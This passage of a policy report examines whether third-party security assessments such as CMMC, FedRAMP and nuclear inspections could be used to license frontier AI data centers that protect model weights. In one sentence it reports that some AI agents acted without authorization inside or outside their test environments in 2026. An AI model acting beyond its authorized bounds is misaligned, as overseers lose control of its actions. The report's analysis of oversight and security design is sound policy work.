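3. An independent technical agency returned without warning to repeat some of the readings at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that each reading had a 20 percent chance of a re-check.
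4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks.

The other half kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Toward the end of the second year, the researchers had the same technical agencies re-measure a random sample of those plants too, so they could compare the auditors' reports with the agencies' measurements in both groups.

Under the old arrangement, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new arrangement, the rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6 percent.

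Some audit firms worked at the same time for plants that chose and paid them and under an arrangement where the plant did neither, and they reported more truthfully under the second. The improvement therefore came from changing the terms on which the same auditors worked, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Average emissions at plants under the new arrangement then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely readings vary. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, which fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit.

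The researchers introduced all four changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that linking pay to accuracy helped on its own. An agency that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller effect. The researchers also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries.

### From smokestacks to computer networks

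Gujarat's written safeguards look a lot like CMMC's and FedRAMP's. Auditors there needed a qualification, faced expulsion for false reports, and had to leave a client after three years, a rule neither American program appears to have. Yet nearly three in ten audits were false. This makes it hard to argue that American assessors must be reliable because they follow similar rules.

The problem may be smaller in the United States, however. A C3PAO sends a team and charges $30,000 or more, enough to pay for the work, whereas many Gujarat auditors were paid too little to take the readings at all. An American assessor who knowingly issues a false certificate also risks a fraud case. And the researchers chose Gujarat partly because the people involved already agreed that the system there was broken.

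Security assessments are also harder to re-check than measurements of chimney smoke, which a second laboratory can repeat with nearly the same result. Two honest assessors can disagree about the same network. When the inspector general's auditors followed DIBCAC's assessors to three candidate C3PAOs, they disagreed with DIBCAC about two of them, in both cases only over the requirement to disable accounts after a set period without use.

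One candidate had two employees and had never set a period. DIBCAC passed that firm, reasoning that two people were unlikely to need the rule. The other had a 90-day rule for individual accounts but none for shared accounts, which DIBCAC's assessors treated as prohibited anyway. Since a candidate fails for missing a single requirement, both would have failed under the auditors' reading. DIBCAC's parent agency later conceded the first case and disputed the second.

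Nobody was paying DIBCAC to be lenient, so docking its assessors' pay for each disagreement found in a re-check would have punished honest differences of interpretation. Re-checks therefore suit conditions with a factual answer. One example is the speed cap on the link to Tamarack's weight storage, which a second team can test by sending data through the link. If the assessor reported 100 kilobytes a second and the second team measures four megabytes a second, either one of them is wrong or somebody changed the link in between, and the change logs should show which. A re-check of Tamarack's program against insider threats would mostly produce a second opinion, because whether the program is good is a matter of judgment.

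CMMC could run a version of the re-checks without new technology. DIBCAC already has the power to reassess a certified company and override the private assessor. In mid-2026, C3PAOs were issuing certificates at a rate of about 2,500 a year, so re-checking at Gujarat's rate of 20 percent would mean about 500 re-checks a year. That is probably too many for DIBCAC if each re-check covers all 110 requirements. The load might be manageable if each re-check covered ten factual requirements, chosen at random on the morning of the visit.

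For a compute license, the agency could collect a flat fee from Tamarack, assign an accredited assessor, and pay that assessor itself. Tamarack would still bear the cost, but it could no longer reward leniency with next year's contract. It also couldn't choose a firm it trusts with the details of how it guards its weights, so the agency would have to let it object to an assessor for good reason. With only a few dozen frontier facilities, re-checks would take a long time to show which assessors were careless.

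### Does the threat of expulsion keep assessors honest?

Defenders of client-paid assessment reply that a firm caught passing clients that should have failed could lose its accreditation and, with it, every client in the program. For a firm like Schellman, which assesses companies against dozens of frameworks, a scandal in one program could also damage its business in the others. A large, established assessor therefore has more reason to be careful than a small one that depends on a few customers.

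But the threat only works if somebody detects a bad assessment and acts on it. Gujarat's regulator could also decertify auditors, but it believed their reports were too inaccurate to use and reviewed most of them only as a formality, so it was unlikely to catch the false ones.

In the one disciplinary case ProPublica describes, FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can eventually lead to loss of accreditation. The former reviewer said FedRAMP thought Kratos should be pushing Microsoft harder. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training. The reviewer also said Kratos was one of the two firms that had told FedRAMP in confidence about the trouble with GCC High. Other assessors might conclude that speaking up in private won't protect them, or they might equally conclude that they should put their doubts in the official report.

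After the 2025 audit, the inspector general recommended that the Pentagon have the Cyber AB check every firm's quality control lead within 30 days and suspend the authorization of any firm whose lead was not certified. Suspension was the Pentagon's heaviest penalty. Officials agreed in part, saying they would change the contract and check the qualification when firms were reauthorized. The government's oversight database lists the recommendation as open. Reauthorizing every firm may well have fixed the problem, but it also meant the Pentagon did not have to single out any firm.

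The number of assessors expelled each year would help test the defenders' reply. Neither the inspector general's audit nor GAO's 2026 report gives that number for C3PAOs, and ProPublica gives none for FedRAMP's assessors. A count of zero could mean that the assessors are honest or that nobody re-checks their work. A licensing agency could remove that ambiguity by publishing how many assessments it re-checked and how many assessors it suspended.

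## What a certificate shows about resistance to capable attackers

If an honest, well-trained assessor certifies Tamarack, the certificate is direct evidence only that the required security measures were in place on the day of the assessment. A licensing agency has to infer whether they are still in place and whether they would stop a particular attacker, such as a foreign intelligence service, which is the main worry where a leading AI model is stored.

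The inference can be good for one attacker and poor for another. Imagine that 1,000 companies apply for a certificate. Half of them could keep out ordinary criminals, and 40 of that half could also keep out a foreign intelligence service. Suppose 90 percent of the companies that can stop criminals pass, along with 20 percent of those that can't:

- 450 companies that can stop criminals pass, including 36 that can also stop the intelligence service.
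- 100 companies that can't stop either also pass.
- Of the 550 certified companies, 82 percent can stop criminals, compared with 50 percent of all applicants.
- About 7 percent can stop the intelligence service, compared with 4 percent of all applicants.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern will appear whenever a company can pass without being able to resist the attacker in question, even if every assessor is careful and honest.

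### How assessors reach a verdict

NIST's assessment guide for SP 800-171 gives assessors three methods: examining documents and settings, interviewing staff, and testing. To check the rule on disabling unused accounts, a C3PAO's assessor might read the policy, ask an administrator how often she removes accounts, and look through the account list. The assessor chooses the methods for each check. Testing usually means operating a control to see whether it works, for instance by trying to log in without the second factor.

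Assessors often check a sample of machines. If Harlan Tool has 60 computers, three of them lack an important update, and the assessor picks ten at random, the chance of missing all three is about 57 percent. A larger sample would be more likely to include one of the three, but it would still leave out any machine missing from Harlan's list.

Documents can also leave out important facts. ProPublica reports that Microsoft's written security plan for GCC High didn't mention that engineers in China helped maintain the system. Microsoft acknowledged the omission but said it had told Justice Department officials about the foreign engineers before 2020. A department employee said officials learned of the arrangement from ProPublica's reporting.

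A CMMC Level 2 assessment doesn't require anyone to try to break in. FedRAMP's assessors have traditionally done so, within limits agreed with the provider. A thief has more options than these assessors. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 ways to attack an organization that holds a valuable model, including bribing employees, getting an accomplice hired, tampering with a supplier's code and picking up stray signals from equipment. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

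### What CMMC Level 3 adds

The 110 requirements at Level 2 describe a well-run network. The 24 that Level 3 adds focus more on finding and containing an intruder who is already inside. Under the CMMC regulation, a Level 3 company needs a security operations center that runs around the clock, a team that can respond quickly to incidents, and staff who search the network for intruders even without an alert. It must also isolate systems from one another and have experts try to break in at least once a year.

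These are much better defenses against a state-backed attacker. But the company arranges its own break-in test, and the Pentagon's assessors mainly check that it meets the requirement, so a company could pass with a test run by people far less capable than such an attacker.

The Pentagon also left out the other 11 requirements in SP 800-172, the document from which it took the 24. One requires two people to authorize critical operations, and another requires decoys and similar tricks to mislead intruders. Two-person authorization would be especially useful at Tamarack, because it would stop a night-shift administrator from copying a model alone.

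### The theft of email from an authorized service

In May and June 2023, hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud email service and read the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organizations. The victims included the US commerce secretary and ambassador to China. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a federal panel of officials and private experts, linked the hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, to China's government. ProPublica reports that the hackers got into GCC, the cheaper of Microsoft's government clouds, and that FedRAMP had authorized GCC.

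When someone logs in to a cloud email service, the provider issues a token, a digitally signed pass that the mail server accepts as proof of identity. Anyone who holds the signing key can create tokens in other people's names. Storm-0558 had a key that Microsoft created in 2016, and Microsoft still didn't know how the group had obtained it when the board finished its review.

Two mistakes made the key useful. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but that year it stopped changing such keys by hand after a large outage, and it had no automatic system to do so instead. The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open business and government mailboxes. Multifactor login would not have helped, because a forged token makes it appear that the user has already logged in.

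The halt in key changes shows how a sound practice can lapse between assessments. The board also concluded that government compliance requirements "do not consistently require sound practices around key management or token issuance." An assessor who applied them correctly might therefore have passed a service that still accepted a seven-year-old key. The intrusion is good evidence that the requirements missed an important danger, but not that an assessor made a mistake.

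Better methods already existed. Google, for example, relied as far as possible on tokens it recorded in a database when issuing them, so its systems could reject any token it had never issued. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended updating NIST's control catalog, having FedRAMP re-examine older authorizations, and having government experts conduct special reviews of authorized services in especially serious situations.

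GSA told ProPublica that agencies judge for themselves whether a service is safe to use, and that FedRAMP makes sure they have the information to do so. White House guidance from 2024 gave FedRAMP the larger role of analyzing and confirming providers' security claims. Under GSA's narrower view, an authorization never guaranteed that the service could withstand a group like Storm-0558.

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed another breach, in which Russian intelligence had read highly sensitive corporate email. The hackers also reached some source code and internal systems. A FedRAMP assessment covers the service that agencies buy, so it probably would not have covered the company's own email. A license for Tamarack could leave the same gap if the assessor examined the data center but not the head office, where engineers have passwords for it.

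A serious breach at one certified service doesn't show how often certified services fail. To measure that, a researcher would have to compare them with similar services that had no certificate.

### Do certified companies have fewer breaches?

Comparing breaches at certified and uncertified companies is difficult because careful companies are more likely to seek certification and might have fewer breaches even without it. They also tend to keep better records, which can make them look worse because they detect more of their breaches. The State Department discovered the 2023 intrusion into its email because it had paid for Microsoft's premium logs and written its own alert. A customer without those logs could have lost just as many emails and reported no breach.

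The nearest evidence concerns Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that companies must join before bidding for some public contracts. It has five groups of controls: firewalls, secure settings, access control (including two-factor login), malware protection and prompt updates. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) studied 45 breaches from the files of a security services company. It drew each attack as a tree of events and marked the points where a control could have stopped it.

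In one case, the Black Basta ransomware group stole data and shut down servers. Secure settings could have blocked the attackers' first programs, access controls could have stopped them from creating new accounts, and a firewall could have blocked a remote connection. Across the 45 cases, the researchers concluded that the five controls could stop most attacks in the early stages. Once attackers had got further in, companies often also needed backups, logging, monitoring or other measures.

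The researchers judged the controls with hindsight and assumed that each worked as intended. They also studied breaches only at one security company's clients, and most of those breaches began with phishing or a software flaw. An earlier study, from 2015, found that the scheme's controls mitigated 131 of 200 known software vulnerabilities. Neither study compares breach rates at certified and uncertified companies, so neither shows that a certificate makes a breach less likely. Similarly, *sec-certs* (2023) found no systematic research on the security of products certified under schemes such as Common Criteria. A comparison of breach rates would still be premature for CMMC, because C3PAOs began issuing certificates in earnest only in early 2025.

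These studies support the reply that certification raises the minimum level of security. Multifactor login defeats an attacker who has only bought or guessed a password, and an outside check should catch at least some of the companies that falsely claim to use it. Harlan Tool would gain a lot from that, since many of its attackers would probably move on to an easier target. An intelligence service that wanted Tamarack's model would keep trying, because it would have few other places to get it.

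### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades security for AI model weights by the attackers it should withstand. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people at leading AI companies, and estimated which attacks each class of attacker could carry out. It then assigned defenses to the lowest security level where those attacks became feasible. It also listed tests that organizations should run on themselves, which become more demanding at higher levels.

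| Level | Attackers a site should probably stop | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Mandatory outside reviews and rewards for reported flaws |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ongoing penetration tests, plus an elite, well-funded outside team |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | More rigorous than SL3 |
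| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | More rigorous than SL4 |

SL4 attacks differ from SL3 attacks in kind as well as in the effort behind them. Eight of the 38 attack methods RAND lists are probably infeasible for attackers up to the SL3 level but feasible for state-backed groups. A site could meet every SL3 requirement without preparing for any of the eight.

RAND names some of the CMMC standards in its lists. The table separates RAND's statements from a judgment based on each scheme's controls.

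| Scheme | RAND's placement | Position inferred from its controls |
|---|---|---|
| CMMC Level 2 | Its source, SP 800-171, is one SL3 measure among many | SL2 at best |
| CMMC Level 3 | Its measures are a future addition to SL3 | Between SL2 and SL3 |
| FedRAMP High | Not named in the summaries of SL1 to SL3 | Between SL2 and SL3 |

CMMC Level 2 may fall short even of RAND's SL2, which calls for hardware security keys for sensitive access, monitoring of every copy of the weights, and outside security tests. CMMC Level 3 and FedRAMP High go further by requiring penetration tests and closer monitoring. But neither calls for dedicated storage devices for model weights or interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, which RAND lists at SL3. When the Commerce Department based its 2025 diffusion rule on FedRAMP High, it had to add conditions like these separately.

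The cap on data leaving Tamarack's storage would fit better in SL4, where RAND lists hardware-enforced limits on output. A site could hold any of these three certificates without such a cap.

RAND describes its lists as estimated minimum requirements and says they are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime." The experts agreed more about what weaker attackers can do than about what the strongest can do. The upper levels, which a frontier facility would depend on most, are therefore the least certain.

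### Standards for the top level

The most detailed attempt at a standard for SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), a draft from the nonprofit SL5 Task Force. It was written with input from security staff at AI companies, among others, and assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The goal is for AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

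Their design has no connection to outside networks. The weights sit in separate enclaves that run only approved code, and a physical limit on outgoing data is meant to stop theft even if the other defenses fail. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted storage devices. The group concedes that this might make training one model across distant sites infeasible.

An assessor can't yet certify a site against the draft. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, and it hasn't yet been compared with FedRAMP High and other existing standards. The group also doesn't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. Some of the necessary hardware may not exist, because the makers of current commercial AI chips don't design their protections to withstand physical attack.

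The draft's process for accrediting buildings is weak. It adapts the government's rules for rooms that hold top-level intelligence but would let the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the building. That is close to self-attestation for some of the most important protections in the standard.

A later RAND report extends the five levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques behind AI progress. These are harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach the top level.

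CMMC, FedRAMP and RAND's security levels address human attackers, not AI agents that act without authorization inside or outside their test environments, as some did in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues count such models as an insider threat but have not yet added defenses specific to them.

### Testing by capable attackers

An agency could get better evidence about resistance by having a skilled team try to steal a decoy file. At Tamarack, engineers could store one the size of the real weights. For SL3, RAND recommends an elite outside team with substantial funding, access to the design and code, and permission to test insider threats. One tester might use a night-shift administrator's account while others look for forgotten cables or try to talk their way past the guards.

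If the team copied the decoy, the agency would know that the site was vulnerable and how the theft worked. A failed attempt would be weaker evidence. If a team with these skills could succeed half the time, the site would still withstand three independent attempts in a row one time in eight. It would withstand ten only about one time in a thousand, but that many tests would be expensive. The results would also apply only to attackers of similar ability, and a state agency could spend two years on an attack, while a consultant might have two weeks.

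The agency should therefore ask about the team as well as the result. A useful report would give the team's budget, time, starting access and any methods it wasn't allowed to use, along with how long the site's staff took to notice the intrusion. A team that spent a month inside the network would have exposed a serious weakness even if it failed to reach the decoy.

### Measuring security every day

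Break-in tests are occasional, so an agency would also need measurements that show whether the defenses are working between tests. These are most useful when they track what an attacker would exploit. For example, a daily list of the age of every signing key would have shown the 2016 key long before Storm-0558 used it. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that an alert for aging keys was one of several measures that would have left the key invalid by 2023.

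At Tamarack, the agency could measure the data leaving the weight storage. With a cap of about 11 gigabytes a day, copying a two-terabyte model would take six months. Meters on the known links would miss the backup link, but engineers could also count the data leaving the storage devices and subtract the traffic on the known links. Any difference would point to another route, though the comparison would not reveal an idle link. An independent team would need to check the meters, because an insider who can copy the weights may also be able to change the readings.

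Alerts also depend on staff to investigate them. State Department staff investigated the activity an alert flagged in June 2023, even though the alert had raised false alarms before and the activity could have passed for normal. An agency could test whether Tamarack's staff would do the same by planting harmless activity that looks suspicious at random times and recording how often they followed it up.

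Even good results go out of date when attackers improve. According to DefenseScoop, Kirsten Davies of the Pentagon told a conference in 2026 that contractors had to defend against attacks at a speed and scale never seen before, which she linked to frontier AI models. A team that failed to steal the decoy in March might succeed in September with better tools, even if Tamarack had changed nothing.

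## Applying the model to a few dozen facilities

Hiring skilled attackers to test every site would cost far too much across 80,000 defense contractors. It might be practical for frontier facilities because there are so few, although the number depends on how large a facility must be to need a license.

### Counting sites and owners

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images and building permits. In late November 2026 it was tracking 99 of them, mostly in the United States, with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power (electricity for computing hardware). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis was the largest at 1,246 megawatts (MW). Amazon's New Carlisle, in Indiana, was the only other site above 1,000 MW. At least three more exceeded 500 MW: Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas; Meta's Prometheus; and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta.

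A longer list, with the power of each site, appears in *Map & projects*, a third-party copy of Epoch's table from June 2026. It gives these counts for the United States:

| Threshold | Sites | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| 500 MW | 4 | At least 3 |
| 300 MW | 10 | At least 6 |
| 100 MW | 27 | At least 8 |

Five companies owned 22 of the 27 sites above 100 MW. Google had nine, Microsoft and Meta had four each, Amazon had three and SpaceXAI had two.

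These counts are rough. About 80 percent of the estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), so a site listed at 500 MW could easily have 360 or 700. The estimates are also inconsistent. The June table put Prometheus at 631 MW. In November, Epoch AI left it out of a top five whose smallest site was 473 MW, then listed it at 676 MW a few days later. A regulator couldn't base a legal duty on numbers like these, so a licensing law would have to make owners report their own capacity. The list also covered only about 44 percent of the world's AI computing power in September, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

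Power is also an imperfect measure of a site's computing capacity. New Carlisle has 63 percent more power than Fairwater Atlanta but only about 6 percent more computing capacity, because the two sites use different chips. A threshold set only in megawatts would favor owners of newer chips, so the law should probably count computing capacity as well.

Any fixed threshold will cover more sites every year. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) reports 84 new proposals worldwide for data centers above 100 MW in the first half of 2026. Many may never open, but a 100 MW threshold could soon cover a hundred or more American sites. A 300 MW threshold would keep the number in the dozens for longer.

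The law would also have to specify who holds the license. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Anthropic uses it. Epoch can only guess that Meta will own the chips at one planned site in Cedar Rapids. The owner of a building usually controls the doors and power, while the tenant may control the software that handles the weights. If only one of them held the license, the other could break a condition without losing anything. The simplest answer is to license the operator and require each tenant that stores frontier weights there to sign an agreement to meet the conditions under its control.

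### A staffing estimate

Suppose the threshold covers 40 sites. Each gets a team of 12 assessors for 10 weeks a year, which comes to 4,800 person-weeks. If a full-time assessor does 44 weeks of this work a year, the job takes about 110 assessors.

The team size and the ten weeks are assumptions, since nobody has yet assessed a frontier facility for a license. The table varies them.

| Case | Sites | Assessors per site | Weeks per site | Full-time staff |
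|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter checks at the largest sites | 25 | 8 | 6 | 27 |
| Starting case | 40 | 12 | 10 | 109 |
| Twice as many sites | 80 | 12 | 10 | 218 |
| A low threshold after several years of growth | 150 | 12 | 10 | 409 |
| Double the team for double the time | 40 | 24 | 20 | 436 |

Managers, reviewers and trainers might increase the headcount by half. Including them, the most demanding case needs about 650 people, fewer than the 1,100 certified assessors CMMC had in August 2026. The starting case costs about $65 million a year, or $1.6 million per site, at the $337 an hour that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges for its professional staff. That is small compared with the capital cost of a site, which Epoch estimates at $31.2 billion for Abilene.

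The Cyber AB's Matthew Travis ruled out government inspection of defense contractors because the Pentagon could never hire enough inspectors. That objection is weaker for a few dozen AI data centers, since an agency could hire the 110 inspectors needed.

Finding people with the right skills would be harder. Suppose two of the 12 team members must understand AI chips and the firmware that runs on them. Assessing 40 sites would then take 800 person-weeks of specialist work, enough for about 18 people. If five of the 18 left for better-paid jobs at a chipmaker, the agency would have no chip specialists for 11 sites that year. Training general assessors wouldn't fill the gap, and anyone who already knows a chip's firmware well has probably worked for the company that makes it or for one that buys it in bulk.

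Inspectors would need security clearances to see classified intelligence about how foreign services attack data centers, which further limits who could do the job. The clearance investigation can take many months, and with rare exceptions the government clears only US citizens, while many chip engineers in the United States are citizens of other countries. The agency might have to let some specialists work without seeing the intelligence, under a cleared team leader who decides what they should look for.

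The record of DIBCAC, the Pentagon's team of assessors, is good evidence that a government team could handle this many sites. GAO's figures imply that DIBCAC had passed at least 106 would-be C3PAOs by December 2025, in about five years, along with its other work. But those assessments were much smaller, and none involved tracing cables across a campus that uses as much electricity as a city. They are therefore weak evidence that a government team could handle the complexity of frontier AI data centers.

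### How the government inspects nuclear plants

Nuclear power is the closest American example of government licensing for a few dozen dangerous and expensive sites. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees roughly 95 reactors at about 55 sites, and it oversees the companies that run them directly, without a private certifier.

The NRC has traditionally stationed at least two of its own inspectors, called resident inspectors, at each plant, or roughly 110 people in total, about the same number as in the staffing example above. They work there every day and can enter most areas unannounced. To keep residents from growing too close to the staff they watch, the NRC moves them to another plant after several years. A resident at Tamarack would be more likely than a visiting team to notice an engineer plugging in a backup link.

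Each plant must also withstand a mock attack about once every three years. The NRC describes the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, including their numbers, weapons and inside help, and keeps the details secret. A trained team then tries to reach equipment whose destruction could release radiation. Describing the attackers fixes a weakness of CMMC, whose certificates don't specify any. A licensing agency could write a similar description for each class of site, perhaps based on RAND's security levels. Testing 40 sites every three years would require about 13 mock attacks a year.

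Even this program had a conflict of interest. In 2004 the nuclear industry's trade association hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers. Wackenhut also provided the guards at about half the plants, so its attackers would sometimes test their own colleagues. Congress responded in 2005 by requiring the NRC to reduce such conflicts. An agency that licenses AI data centers should hire its own mock attackers from the start.

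Licensees pay for nearly all of this. The law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to recover about 100 percent of its budget, apart from some excluded amounts, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). The NRC charges by the hour for application reviews and some inspections, and adds a fixed annual fee. For fiscal year 2026, it proposed to collect $189.4 million in hourly charges and $630.3 million in annual fees, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees* puts the annual fee for an operating reactor at $5,554,000.

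If 40 frontier facilities each paid the reactor fee, the agency would collect $222 million a year. At the NRC's hourly rate, that would pay for the work of about 375 people, more than three times the number in the starting case.

A nuclear plant pays the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) but cannot pick a friendlier inspector or go to another regulator. The NRC's 2026 rule added fixed caps on the fees for licensing work, which the agency says give applicants financial certainty. A data center agency should be careful about copying the caps, because an applicant that answers questions slowly could use up the paid hours before reviewers reach the hard problems. A company of Microsoft's size hardly needs a cap anyway. At $337 an hour, the 480 hours FedRAMP spent on GCC High would have cost Microsoft about $162,000.

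The comparison with nuclear reactors has limits. Reactor designs change slowly, and the NRC has had decades to learn how reactors fail. AI data centers replace their hardware every few years, and NIST's security guidance for them is still a draft. Nuclear inspectors also deal mostly with accidents and armed intruders, whereas an attacker could steal a model remotely.

### What gets harder when there are few sites

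Having few sites makes the government's job easier but weakens a private market. If three accredited firms divided the 40 sites, each would have about 13. An owner with a third of all American sites, Google's share in the June table, could then supply one firm's entire income from this work. A C3PAO, by comparison, issued about 22 certificates a year at the mid-2026 pace, so it would lose less than 5 percent of its assessment business if Harlan Tool left.

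The regulator would depend on the firms as well. If it expelled one of three for careless work, 13 sites would have no assessor, and the other two could hardly absorb them within a year. Knowing this, the firms wouldn't worry much about expulsion. Few new firms would enter to replace them, because the whole market would be worth about $65 million a year and an entrant would have to find chip specialists and pay for secure systems before its first assignment.

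A refusal would also be expensive. If Abilene's owner writes off the $31.2 billion over five years, each idle day wastes about $17 million, and a ten-week wait would waste about $1.2 billion, hundreds of times the cost of the assessment. The owner would lobby every official who might listen, and some of those officials might need the capacity themselves.

Government inspectors feel this pressure too. In the autumn of 2001 the NRC's staff wanted the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year to check the reactor's lid for cracks. The owner objected, and the NRC, which had resident inspectors at the plant the whole time, let it run until mid-February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten a large hole through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the high-pressure water. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the NRC had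 made the decision largely to limit the owner's financial loss.

Some waivers will be necessary, because a rule may turn out to be impossible to meet or an emergency may require the machines. The danger is that a waiver granted to one large owner becomes an argument for the other four. A law could make waivers harder to hand out quietly:

- A named senior official signs each waiver and gives the reasons in writing.
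- The waiver expires after 90 days unless the official signs again.
- The operator takes some other measure against the same danger, such as posting a second person in the weight storage room.
- Congress receives the full text in confidence, and the public learns that the waiver exists.

The limits would slow a determined administration but not stop it. The Pentagon suspended third-party certification for every contractor at once, and the head of a licensing agency might be able to do the same unless the law prohibited it.

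### Remedies for a concentrated market

Most of the remedies take decisions away from the assessed company. In the Gujarat experiment, a package that included random assignment and central payment made auditors' reports far more truthful, but those auditors covered hundreds of plants in total.

The agency, not Tamarack, would choose the assessor. With three firms and five large owners, it couldn't choose freely, because an assessment firm may also sell advice or software to several of those owners. It should assign firms by site rather than by owner. A single firm assessing all nine Google sites would know Google's systems well but would depend on Google's goodwill for information. If three firms each assessed three sites, the agency could compare their findings about shared systems, although more people would learn how Google guards its weights.

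Each operator would pay into a common fund, as NRC licensees do, and the agency would pay the assessors from it. Their pay should not depend on how many problems they find. Assessors may still hope for a job at the company they assess or a consulting contract from another part of it, so the law would need to forbid both for several years.

Rotating firms every three years gives each one a reason to be thorough, because its successor may find what it missed. But each new firm needs time to learn the site. If that takes a 12-person team three extra weeks, rotation adds about 480 person-weeks a year across 40 sites, or 11 full-time staff. That is affordable, but with only three firms, the first returns to a site six years after leaving it, and all three may find it convenient not to embarrass one another. Moving individual assessors between firms' teams, or placing a government employee on each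 team, would make that harder.

If officials repeated the assessment at a fifth of the sites, each firm would get two or three re-checks a year, too few to tell careless work from chance errors. They would learn more by testing ten factual conditions at every site, which would give about 130 results per firm. Suppose a careful firm misreports 1 percent of conditions, a careless one misreports 5 percent, and officials investigate any firm with four or more errors in a year. They would catch the careless firm about 89 percent of the time and wrongly investigate the careful one about 4 percent of the time. Sending three people to each site for two weeks would take about 240 person-weeks a year, the work of five or six staff.

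Together these remedies would probably work better than CMMC's rules, but they make it less clear why the firms are needed, since a firm that the agency assigns, pays and re-checks is effectively a government contractor. The firms would still be useful because they can pay a chip specialist more than the civil service can and lend one for six weeks. For 40 sites, a better arrangement may be a government team that leads every assessment and hires private specialists to fill the gaps. The specialists' only client would then be the government, which would want to hear about problems.

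### A buyer's condition and a regulator's license

When Harlan Tool fails its CMMC assessment, it loses a customer but can still make brackets for anyone else. If an agency denied Tamarack a license, Tamarack couldn't run its own machines for anyone. Denying the license takes away much more, so American law requires more of a government that does it.

The Pentagon already has broad power to set terms for what it buys, and Congress also told it to create the framework that became CMMC. An agency can require a license from a private data center only if Congress has given it that power. Under the "major questions" doctrine, which the Supreme Court named in 2022, an agency also needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political importance. The doctrine would very likely apply to licensing sites that cost tens of billions of dollars. An agency that relied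 on an older law could lose in court, so Congress would have to pass a new law that sets the licensing threshold, states the purpose of the security conditions and grants the right to inspect.

**Appeals.** A license holder has stronger rights than a company that fails a CMMC assessment. Before an agency suspends or revokes a license, the Administrative Procedure Act generally requires it to give written notice and a chance to correct the problem, unless the violation was willful or public health, interest or safety requires faster action. The company can then challenge the decision in federal court.

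These rights affect what the assessor must produce. If the agency shut Tamarack over the backup link, a judge would want to see the evidence. A certificate, or a note that it had lapsed, would be weak evidence on its own. The agency would need the full report, the test data, and a way for the judge to read them without making the site's weaknesses public.

The Constitution limits how much public power Congress can give to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for the whole industry. It objected especially to giving private people power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme in which private boards proposed prices and a government commission approved or changed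 them. The Court used similar reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), letting the Federal Communications Commission rely on a private company to help run a subsidy fund because the commission kept the power to decide.

A license that copied CMMC's design would look vulnerable by this standard. A private firm issues the certificate, a private nonprofit hears the final appeal, and no official has to read the report. This arrangement is easier to defend when the government is a customer choosing its suppliers. If the same two bodies could close Tamarack, its lawyers would argue that no public officer had made the decision and that the certifying firm might hope to win business from Tamarack's competitors.

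FedRAMP's design fits a license better because a government official makes the decision. But the official must review the assessor's report. If she signs every favorable report unread, the private assessor is making the decision in practice, and an operator that lost its license could use that history in court.

In aviation, Congress has gone further by allowing the Federal Aviation Administration to let qualified private people carry out inspections and even issue certificates. The agency can withdraw that permission at any time, and anyone affected by a private inspector's action can ask the agency to reconsider it. A compute licensing law could copy both provisions. But the Boeing 737 MAX case is a warning against delegating too much. The agency had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, and after two crashes killed 346 people, congressional investigators concluded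 that the agency's oversight of Boeing had been inadequate.

### When to check

A CMMC certificate covers a network that already exists, but the largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years and open in stages. Epoch AI raised its estimate of Abilene's capacity from 421 to 618 MW on October 28, 2026, and recorded a further expansion to 824 MW four days later (*AI data centers updates*, 2026). Capacity at Lake Mariner rose from 42 to 210 MW in a single entry. An assessor who visited either site in September would have examined a much smaller facility.

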